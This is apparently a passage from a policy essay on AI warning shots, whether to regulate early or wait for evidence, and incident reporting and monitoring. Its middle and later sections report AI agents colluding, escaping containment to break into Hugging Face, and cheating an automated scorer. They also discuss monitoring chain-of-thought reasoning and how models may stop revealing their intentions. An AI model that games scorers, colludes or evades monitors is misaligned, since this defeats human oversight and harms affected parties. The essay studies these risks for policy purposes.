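Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing, so S is 0. After a warning shot, both players believe that each would lose 400 in a catastrophe, instead of the 100 they believed before. The next table shows how high V has to be in each case.

| V must exceed this for... | D = 100 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| leading to beat following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
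| the leader to expect a gain | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| the two players together to expect a gain | 62.5 | 212.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region", because a rational player there deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. The warning widens this region without slowing anyone down. It can even speed up deployment if a player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With a 5-point advantage in π, the leader's threshold falls to 6.25 when D is 100. When D is 400, the leader would deploy at any value of V to keep the less careful rival from going first.

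The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. Suppose that V is 30 and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so leading looks better. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better still. Once holding back could mean that nobody deploys, D no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a frightening enough warning can stop the race. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which this kind of restraint is possible. In their model, players who choose before a race begins can settle into stable cooperation if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that in a race already under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

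So warnings can still work in the model, but they have to change what rivals expect of each other, and fear alone may not do that. A warning can change beliefs about how *likely* a catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, a modest effect for such a large loss of confidence.

Tan's threshold also depends on the assumption that the follower gets nothing. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the threshold would double to 25, and with equal shares nobody would have a reason to race. Several companies sell competing AI models today, so the race so far looks less extreme than Tan's, although Tan's argument concerns a future AGI that would give its owner dominance. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is a small piece of evidence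 that companies don't always behave like Tan's players.

Tan also accepts that a warning would work if it led governments to change the payoffs. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

### Reasons to expect enough warning

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of a more relaxed view. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades. On this view, organisations adopt a powerful technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and problems come to light while relatively few people depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy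 of resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and repairing many kinds of damage.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of this view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. The incidents of 2026 exposed a different weakness in the view. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the main model involved, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

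They maintain that the incidents support their broader view. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, and were bad at hiding what they had done, when their behaviour became widely known, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. This is strong evidence against the claim that no sign will come before a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about whether people will use the time a sign gives them. Resilience has to be built in advance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for resilience and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

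Others argue that action needn't wait for a disaster, because concern about AI has been growing without one. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. Politicians also have a personal reason to act on a risk that threatens everybody, since, unlike most public dangers, it threatens them too. The usual reply is that most people change their beliefs because of what they feel, not because of an argument. Both can be true of different audiences. A few hundred well-informed officials may be enough to prepare a policy, but passing it could still require an alarmed public.

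### What people did after July 2026

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is a test of these arguments. The table counts days from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible.

| Date (2026) | Days | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI publishes a plan to tighten its research security | Voluntary |
| By 14 September | 55 | Amodei calls for developers to "pace the frontier" | Statement |
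| 9 October | 80 | Anthropic says it has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Voluntary |
| By 3 November | 105 | A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states are investigating | Legal process |
| 9 November | 111 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Statement |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | Legal process |
| 23 November | 125 | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | Statement |
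| 30 November | 132 | The UK prime minister asks nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI | Statement |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans formal investigations | Legal process, not yet begun |

The companies were the first to act. OpenAI's plan includes confining its agents more tightly, testing its own defences regularly, monitoring what models write in their reasoning, and handling incidents through one central process. Both companies later gave outside evaluators closer access to their work. These are the only measures in the table that have already changed how anyone develops AI. They address the faults that led to the break-in, but they are voluntary, so the companies can drop them.

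The legal actions have more force, though they rely on existing laws. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, among other investigations. California has sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, a court could impose real costs on the company. The European investigations may face an obstacle, because some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026).

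The international responses commit governments and companies to little. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). António Guterres's request for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year, reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), is not binding. Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was another attempt to draw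 attention to the risks, and it has no legal force either.

By 5 December, 137 days after the disclosure, the break-in had led to voluntary changes, several legal proceedings and a number of appeals, but no new legal duty. That is slow compared with the technology, though not by the standards of lawmaking, since even California's AI law took 265 days to pass. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grew about 2.4-fold over the same 137 days.

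Some of the responses might have come without the break-in. The UN and UK appeals concern AI in general, and Anthropic was also reacting to its own incidents. The table therefore gives an upper limit on what the break-in prompted in the first four and a half months after it.

Measured against the eight conditions, the episode does fairly well on some and poorly on others. The scores below are a matter of judgement.

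| Condition | Hugging Face break-in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It happened | Met |
| Timely | It did little lasting damage, but nobody knows how soon something worse could follow | Unclear |
| Visceral | Nobody was hurt, and the victim was a technology company | Mostly not met |
| Sudden | The attack took days and became news at once | Met |
| Unexpected | The scale surprised even specialists, but many security experts saw ordinary carelessness | Partly met |
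| Attributed to AI | OpenAI confirmed that its agents did it, but people disagree about who or what was to blame | Partly met |
| Backlash | Calls to slow down grew, though much of the anger fell on OpenAI | Partly met |
| Response ready | Investigators had existing laws to use, but no government had a tested way to slow development | Partly met |

The dispute over blame matters mainly because it affects what happens next. Within two days of the announcement, IANS wrote for security professionals in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Risk* (2026) that even leading laboratories were struggling to contain advanced models. Many AI safety researchers instead saw a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because these labels draw attention away from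 the managers who decided how to run the tests, and because they could give the company a defence.

By the framework's standard, blaming the company instead of AI weakens the warning. In Tan's model, it may strengthen it. A lawsuit that makes developers expect to pay for unsafe systems imposes a cost on the leader alone, which is one of the few things that raises the threshold. Tan would want the money set aside before deployment, so a lawsuit after the event is a weak version of this, but it is still more likely to change a company's calculations than an appeal to the whole world.

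### Was it the last clear warning?

Cotra thinks the break-in was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. She found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had managed to communicate, and that about 700 had worked together on the attack. Most tried to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected, and some gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the rest. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. In August she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

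She argued that there may be no further warning. She expected that within about six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on an automated scorer, but she thought they could easily have hidden from people if that had been their aim. Later agents might hide better, or a company might cover up the problem, and in either case the public would hear nothing.

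Several writers think this kind of reading goes too far. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, that the agents then followed a logical path to an outside server, and that people panicked because they accepted the industry's own stories about how powerful its products are. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about a widely shared description of the agents as secret "AI civilizations". Seth agreed, though, that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need to greatly improve their testing and containment.

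Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out better than they explain what the agents did next. A company's carelessness can let agents escape, but hundreds of agents can organise an attack only if they are capable. But Cotra's "halfway" is an intuitive estimate of a distance that nobody can measure, and agents that can run a hidden operation won't necessarily try to. The July agents were trying to get a better test score. It would take further evidence to show that later ones will aim to keep control of a company's computers.

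The two sides agree on most of the facts, and time alone may not settle the argument. If no similar incident comes to light by the spring of 2027, Kapoor and Narayanan's readers could take that as a sign that better controls are working, and Cotra's readers as a sign that the agents have learned to hide. Suppose the chance of six months without a known incident is 90 percent if the controls work and 60 percent if the agents are hiding. Six such months would then multiply the odds of working controls, relative to hiding, by only 1.5. A thorough search for hidden behaviour that found nothing would be much better evidence that the controls work.

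## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

Governments have to decide how much proof to require before they make a rule. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They write that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

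The idea of entrenchment is new in this edition. The first edition warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, in a passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). People can drop an unnecessary rule once they know better, unless it has become entrenched, in which case it keeps costing money after everyone has seen that it doesn't work. In this edition, therefore, both acting early and waiting can lead to mistakes that are hard to undo.

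A requirement for evidence is harder to meet for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that future systems may bring, researchers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A government that waited for proof could regulate AI-assisted fraud today but might never be able to regulate to prevent loss of control over AI.

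### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied a similar choice in conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, also in 1974, asked when a society should develop wild land if it can't restore the land afterwards and doesn't yet know how much it will value the land.

Suppose flooding a valley for a reservoir would bring a net gain of 60 if the valley has little ecological value and a net loss of 40 if it has a lot, and the two are equally likely. Building now brings 10 on average, so a simple cost-benefit test favours it. But if a survey will settle the question next year, the government can wait and build only if the valley has little ecological value, which brings 30 on average. Economists call the extra 20 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying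 an irreversible commitment. It disappears if the government can drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, because it could then build at once and correct a mistake later.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. People who fear the technology will compare it to the reservoir and say that nobody should release what they can't recall, and people who fear regulation will say the same of a new law. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when people invest in equipment that has only one use. A company that rebuilds its products to comply with a rule doesn't get the money back if the government repeals the rule. Under the theory, the better choice is whichever is easier to reverse, and that differs from case to case.

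The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the valley. If people could learn the valley's value only by building there, they would gain nothing by waiting.

### Adopting a risky technology while learning about it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, waiting means adopting the technology more slowly, so a government that wants to follow their advice has to act early.

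Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back. The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

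In the model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement slows adoption for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the possible damage is small, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

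Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology in each sector according to its risk, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The 40-year figure deserves less weight than the general argument. The example assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users have almost nothing to gain. By the model's formula, the first sector then switches in about year 18. If the new technology started out 20 percent better, the first sector would switch in about year 3 and the last one about eight years sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values.

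Their most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose that an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year, and that there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 a year, which people can discover only by using it. The first year brings an average loss of 2, so a cautious government might forbid the system. But a year of use reveals whether the system does the damage. People stop using it if it does and otherwise gain 10 in the second year, so the second year brings an average gain of 7 and the two years together a gain of 5. If people couldn't stop, the second year would bring another average loss of 2, for a total loss of 4.

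Some AI harms fit Gans's assumption and others fit Acemoglu and Lensman's. A laboratory can't show how a chatbot will change the way children study over several years, and schools can usually stop using it. But before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people break into computers. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and prove that the best safeguard against the worst case is for the regulator to cap how fast a company may scale up a technology, and to revise the cap as information arrives. Their result assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down and that the regulator can enforce the cap.

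The value of extra time also depends on how much safety research achieves in it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed ceiling. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model's risk without protections is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes about 17 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work takes about 34 months. The scenario allows only 30 months for all of development before a rival could catch up.

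### A worked decision

A simple example shows when a government should act before it knows whether a harm is real. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 100, but the harm has only a 20 percent chance of being real. If the government waits, it will find out for certain and adopt the rule only if needed, but a share s of any harm will become irreversible in the meantime.

Acting now costs 10, whatever the truth turns out to be. Waiting costs nothing if the harm isn't real. If it is, the government pays 10 for the rule and society suffers 100s. The average cost of waiting is therefore

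0.2 × (10 + 100s) = 2 + 20s

This is more than 10 when s is greater than 0.4. So the government should act now if more than 40 percent of the harm would become irreversible in the meantime, even though the rule will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

| Share that becomes irreversible | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
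| 0.7 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 10 |

The longer the government waits, the more of the harm becomes irreversible. If a tenth becomes irreversible each year, waiting is justified for up to four years. Those four years have to cover both the research and the time it then takes for a rule to change what companies do, because the harm continues until then.

So far the early rule has been the right one. Now suppose there is a chance w that it is the wrong one and does nothing to prevent the harm. The government would then have paid 10 for nothing and would be in the same position as if it had waited. The average cost of acting now rises to

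10 + w × (2 + 20s)

With a 30 percent chance of error, acting now is better only if s exceeds 0.61. The wrong rule may also be hard to remove, for example because companies have invested in complying with it. The last column of the next table assumes that removing it costs another 10.

| Chance that the early rule is wrong | Act now if s exceeds (rule easy to drop) | Act now if s exceeds (another 10 to remove it) |
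|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.90 | Never |

Doubt about whether a harm is real therefore affects the decision differently from doubt about how to prevent it. In the original example, the government should sometimes act even if there is only a 20 percent chance that the harm is real. But if it has only an even chance of choosing a rule that works, and a mistaken rule is hard to remove, it should wait even if all of the harm will become irreversible.

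### The case for waiting or acting lightly

A rule can do harm that is as hard to notice as the harm it is meant to prevent. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean worse treatment, but if a useful implant never reached the market, the patients it would have helped had no way of knowing, and nobody would have filed an incident report.

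Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI problems to come to light while there is still time to deal with them, and they prefer resilience to restrictions based on a particular forecast. Better computer security helps against hackers whether or not they use AI, so money spent on it isn't wasted if the forecast is wrong. In the worked decision, resilience reduces the harm or the share of it that becomes irreversible, and the government doesn't have to choose the right rule in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies. But resilience does little against a harm so large that nobody would be left to make repairs.

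Others want stronger evidence before any far-reaching rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them and criticises their position. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on advanced AI in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wrote that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of older technology. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

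Marginal risk is a useful idea, and Bommasani and colleagues also recommend it in the California report. Suppose a criminal with a search engine could already do 90 of the 100 units of harm in the worked decision. AI then adds only 10, and the average loss from waiting is at most 4, so a rule that costs 10 isn't worth adopting early. But a new model's marginal risk is uncertain too, and a government that waits for someone to measure it may wait through several generations of models.

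Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which is that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, nobody can supply the 20 percent. Yet a government still has to choose, and its choice makes sense only for some probabilities. In the worked decision, if all of the harm would become irreversible and the early rule would work, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is below about 9 percent. People who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

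### Can waiting stop the evidence from arriving?

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample of the risks. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias is much harder to measure. A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart.

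They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They complain that the seventeen researchers' article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. This is a good reason to check who paid for a study, but it doesn't show that the argument for waiting is wrong, since a person with a financial interest in delay can still be right that a particular rule is premature.

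Their most important claim is that waiting can prevent people from gathering the evidence they are waiting for. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice won't have a record of what its engineers feared. If a government then refuses to require such records until there is proof of danger, the proof may never appear. Anthropic found its April incident within about a day once it had a reason to look, which supports the general point.

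Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting duties immediately. They list 15 measures of this kind. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the European Union, China and the United States, fully required independent risk assessments.

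The worked decision shows why this is attractive. Suppose 60 percent of the harm would become irreversible while a government waits for evidence. The average loss is then 14 if the government waits and 10 if it imposes restrictions now. A reporting rule that adds 1 to the loss but brings the evidence soon enough to halve the irreversible share would lower the total to 9, which is better than either. But if the harm moves faster and 90 percent of it would otherwise become irreversible, the total with the reporting rule is 12, so imposing restrictions now is better.

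Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process regulation. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI, but 15 duties would be harder for a small company to meet than for Google, and reports help only if somebody reads them. The line between the two kinds of rule is also less clear than they suggest, since a developer that needs an outside assessment before releasing a model has to wait for the assessor to finish.

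The two camps have, however, moved closer on this point. After his veto, Newsom asked for the study that became the California report. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harms. They recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events, all of which appear in some form among the 15 measures. The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 is mostly process regulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers around the world agree on, also calls on governments to adopt reporting requirements that generate evidence.

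*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety policy respond to what a model has been shown to do, without waiting for its commercial release. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen, for example, is a concern as soon as it exists. By this standard, a substantive rule requires proof that a model has a dangerous ability, not just a forecast, but regulators don't have to wait until someone has been harmed.

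### When delay multiplies the harm

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting even earlier in some cases. They draw on complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and power grids. Small failures in these systems can cascade, as when a power cut brings down the internet connections that help to run the grid. Kolt and colleagues think AI is becoming this kind of system, because many products depend on the same few models and people are connecting those models to other systems.

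Their main conclusion is that the cost of acting early usually grows by a steady amount, while the cost of delay can multiply. Suppose there is again a 20 percent chance that the harm is real, and a government could adopt a safeguard now or wait six months for better evidence. If the safeguard costs 1 a month, acting now costs an extra 6.

| How the harm grows if it is real | Now | After six months | Average cost of waiting |
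|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 each month | 2 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Doubles each month | 2 | 128 | 25.2 |

Waiting costs less than acting in the first case and about four times as much in the second, even though the two harms look the same when the decision is made.

Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for intervening can get weaker as the evidence gets stronger. Closing a border can keep out a new disease while there are few cases, but achieves little once the disease has spread everywhere. A government that waits for certainty may then correctly conclude that the measure is no longer justified. They recommend that regulators sometimes act on incomplete information, for example by tightening a safety standard after interim results from tests of a model for dangerous abilities.

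The comparison with epidemics works only for harms that spread. A fault in a widely used model can reach thousands of products at once, but a biased hiring program in one company doesn't spread to other companies. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks, and that others still have to work out what their principles mean in particular cases. They don't offer a way to tell early on whether a harm will add up case by case or multiply, and a regulator that assumed that every harm would multiply would adopt many unnecessary rules.

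### What the disagreement turns on

Whether it is better to act early or to wait depends largely on how fast a harm spreads, how much of it people can undo, and whether officials can revise an early rule. These factors vary so much between uses of AI that a general preference for either is hard to defend. The last column below is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Spread | Can people undo the harm? | Can they undo a mistaken early rule? | Better course |
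|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice | Fast | Mostly | Yes | Wait, but monitor |
| A developer publishes weights that could help make a weapon | Immediate | No | Yes, by allowing publication later | Act early |
| Companies use AI to choose job applicants | Gradual | Partly | Slowly, once companies have invested in compliance | Start with reporting and audits |
| Hospitals use AI to diagnose patients | Gradual | Often not | Not for patients who went without it | Run limited trials |

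Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for early action, because a government can lift a ban on publication but can't recall the copies. A ban still does some harm, since researchers and small companies can't use the model while it lasts. In medicine, acting too early and waiting too long can both kill people, so a preference for reversible choices isn't enough to decide between them.

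Figures on how fast AI is spreading can support either acting early or waiting. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10 percent of people use it, and widespread use for tasks like finding recipes doesn't show that people will soon trust it to run a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. But slow adoption protects hospital patients more than it protects victims of hacking, because hackers can use a new model the day it comes out.

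The fear that bad AI rules would become entrenched has so far proved exaggerated, at least for the best-known rules. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office. Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU amended it in 250 days. Policymakers removed or delayed both rules before anyone could learn whether they worked.

Rules that have been in force for decades may be harder to change. The ozone treaty still exempts chemical feedstocks, although they typically leak about seven times as much as governments once assumed. But the treaty was a great success, and waiting in 1987 to measure every leak would have done far more damage than the exemption has.

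## What shortens the delays or makes them less dangerous?

Choosing between acting early and waiting is hardest when evidence arrives late and a response takes years. If people can notice a harm within weeks and have a response ready, they have time to wait for better evidence. Other measures don't shorten the delays, but they slow the harm's growth or limit the damage it does in the meantime.

### Noticing sooner

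Several governments have set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sets exact deadlines. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
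| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |

All three deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they can't shorten the time discovery takes. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to discover its April incident and then six days to publish it. A 15-day limit would have changed nothing, and a 72-hour limit would have saved about three days. The deadlines matter more for incidents that a company would otherwise not disclose.

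Reporting deadlines also apply only to what the law counts as an incident. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under California's law. The EU code fits that case better because it covers cybersecurity breaches. But a very broad definition would give the authorities more reports than they could handle. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for one. A duty to search the records of risky tests would stop companies from avoiding the deadline that way.

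Outside evaluators can check what a company has not checked. Anthropic found its January incident only because staff were gathering records for METR. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

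These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, and the companies can end them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. The comparison with banks also suggests that noticing problems may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The examiners had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

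Automated monitoring works much faster. After the break-in, OpenAI greatly expanded a system that checks its models' actions and written reasoning. It reports that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what this attack looked like, and the next one may look different. The method also fails if models stop writing down what they intend, which partly happened when Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning.

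Slow harms need another kind of reporting because there is no incident to report. Liu proposes that companies regularly report where they deploy robots, which tasks the robots take over, and how workers' hours and pay change. A labour ministry could then see a change in tasks before anyone lost a job. The figures would be misleading if only large companies reported, but collecting them would cost small companies proportionally more.

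### Deciding sooner

A day's warning would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had two weeks' warning from the alert of 27 June, but they let the test continue. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert.

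Anthropic has removed the human decision in some cases. When one of its models tries aggressively to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, a program blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This nearly eliminates the response and delivery delays for this kind of harm.

A public promise by a company or government to take certain steps if a specified trigger occurs is often called an if-then commitment. For example, a developer might promise to add specific protections if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what they would do if they reached them.

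A trigger shortens the response delay, which lets people wait for stronger evidence. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and people need two months to notice that it has reached some level, eight to decide what to do, and two to put the decision into effect. The ability doubles three times in those twelve months, so they have to start when it is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If they have already agreed on the response, they save the eight months. The ability then doubles only once, and they can wait until it is at half the dangerous level.

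It is much harder to choose what to measure. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for finding early indicators, which they name after the birds that warned miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts from several fields what currently prevents the event in question. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, for instance, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
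2. Have the experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for a bottleneck through which all further progress must pass. These are the canaries.

One of the two illustrations concerns voter manipulation. Researchers would first interview people who run online influence campaigns, and might learn that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a convincing bot needs. If many of these depended on recognising the mood of a message, progress on that skill would be the canary, or early warning sign.

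Their other illustration used interviews with 25 experts about what kept existing AI from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They drew the map themselves and found three candidates, including flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations.

Cremer and Whittlestone picked a real bottleneck in the first case, since bots' language skills did improve enormously. But ChatGPT appeared less than two years after they published, so a warning might have left little time to act. They accept that progress after a canary can be very rapid. The problem with flexible memory is different. Developers have improved AI memory bit by bit and nobody can name the day it became flexible, so a canary needs a test with a pass mark if it is to set off a response.

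The method has other risks. A map of bottlenecks is also a research plan for anyone who wants to remove them. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor too many canaries than miss one, which makes sense while a false alarm only takes up some researchers' time, but less sense if it triggers a ban.

People can agree on a trigger more easily when nobody expects to reach it soon, but they are most tempted to change it just before it takes effect. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard shortly before first applying it to a new model. The standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while rivals carried on. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company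 to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

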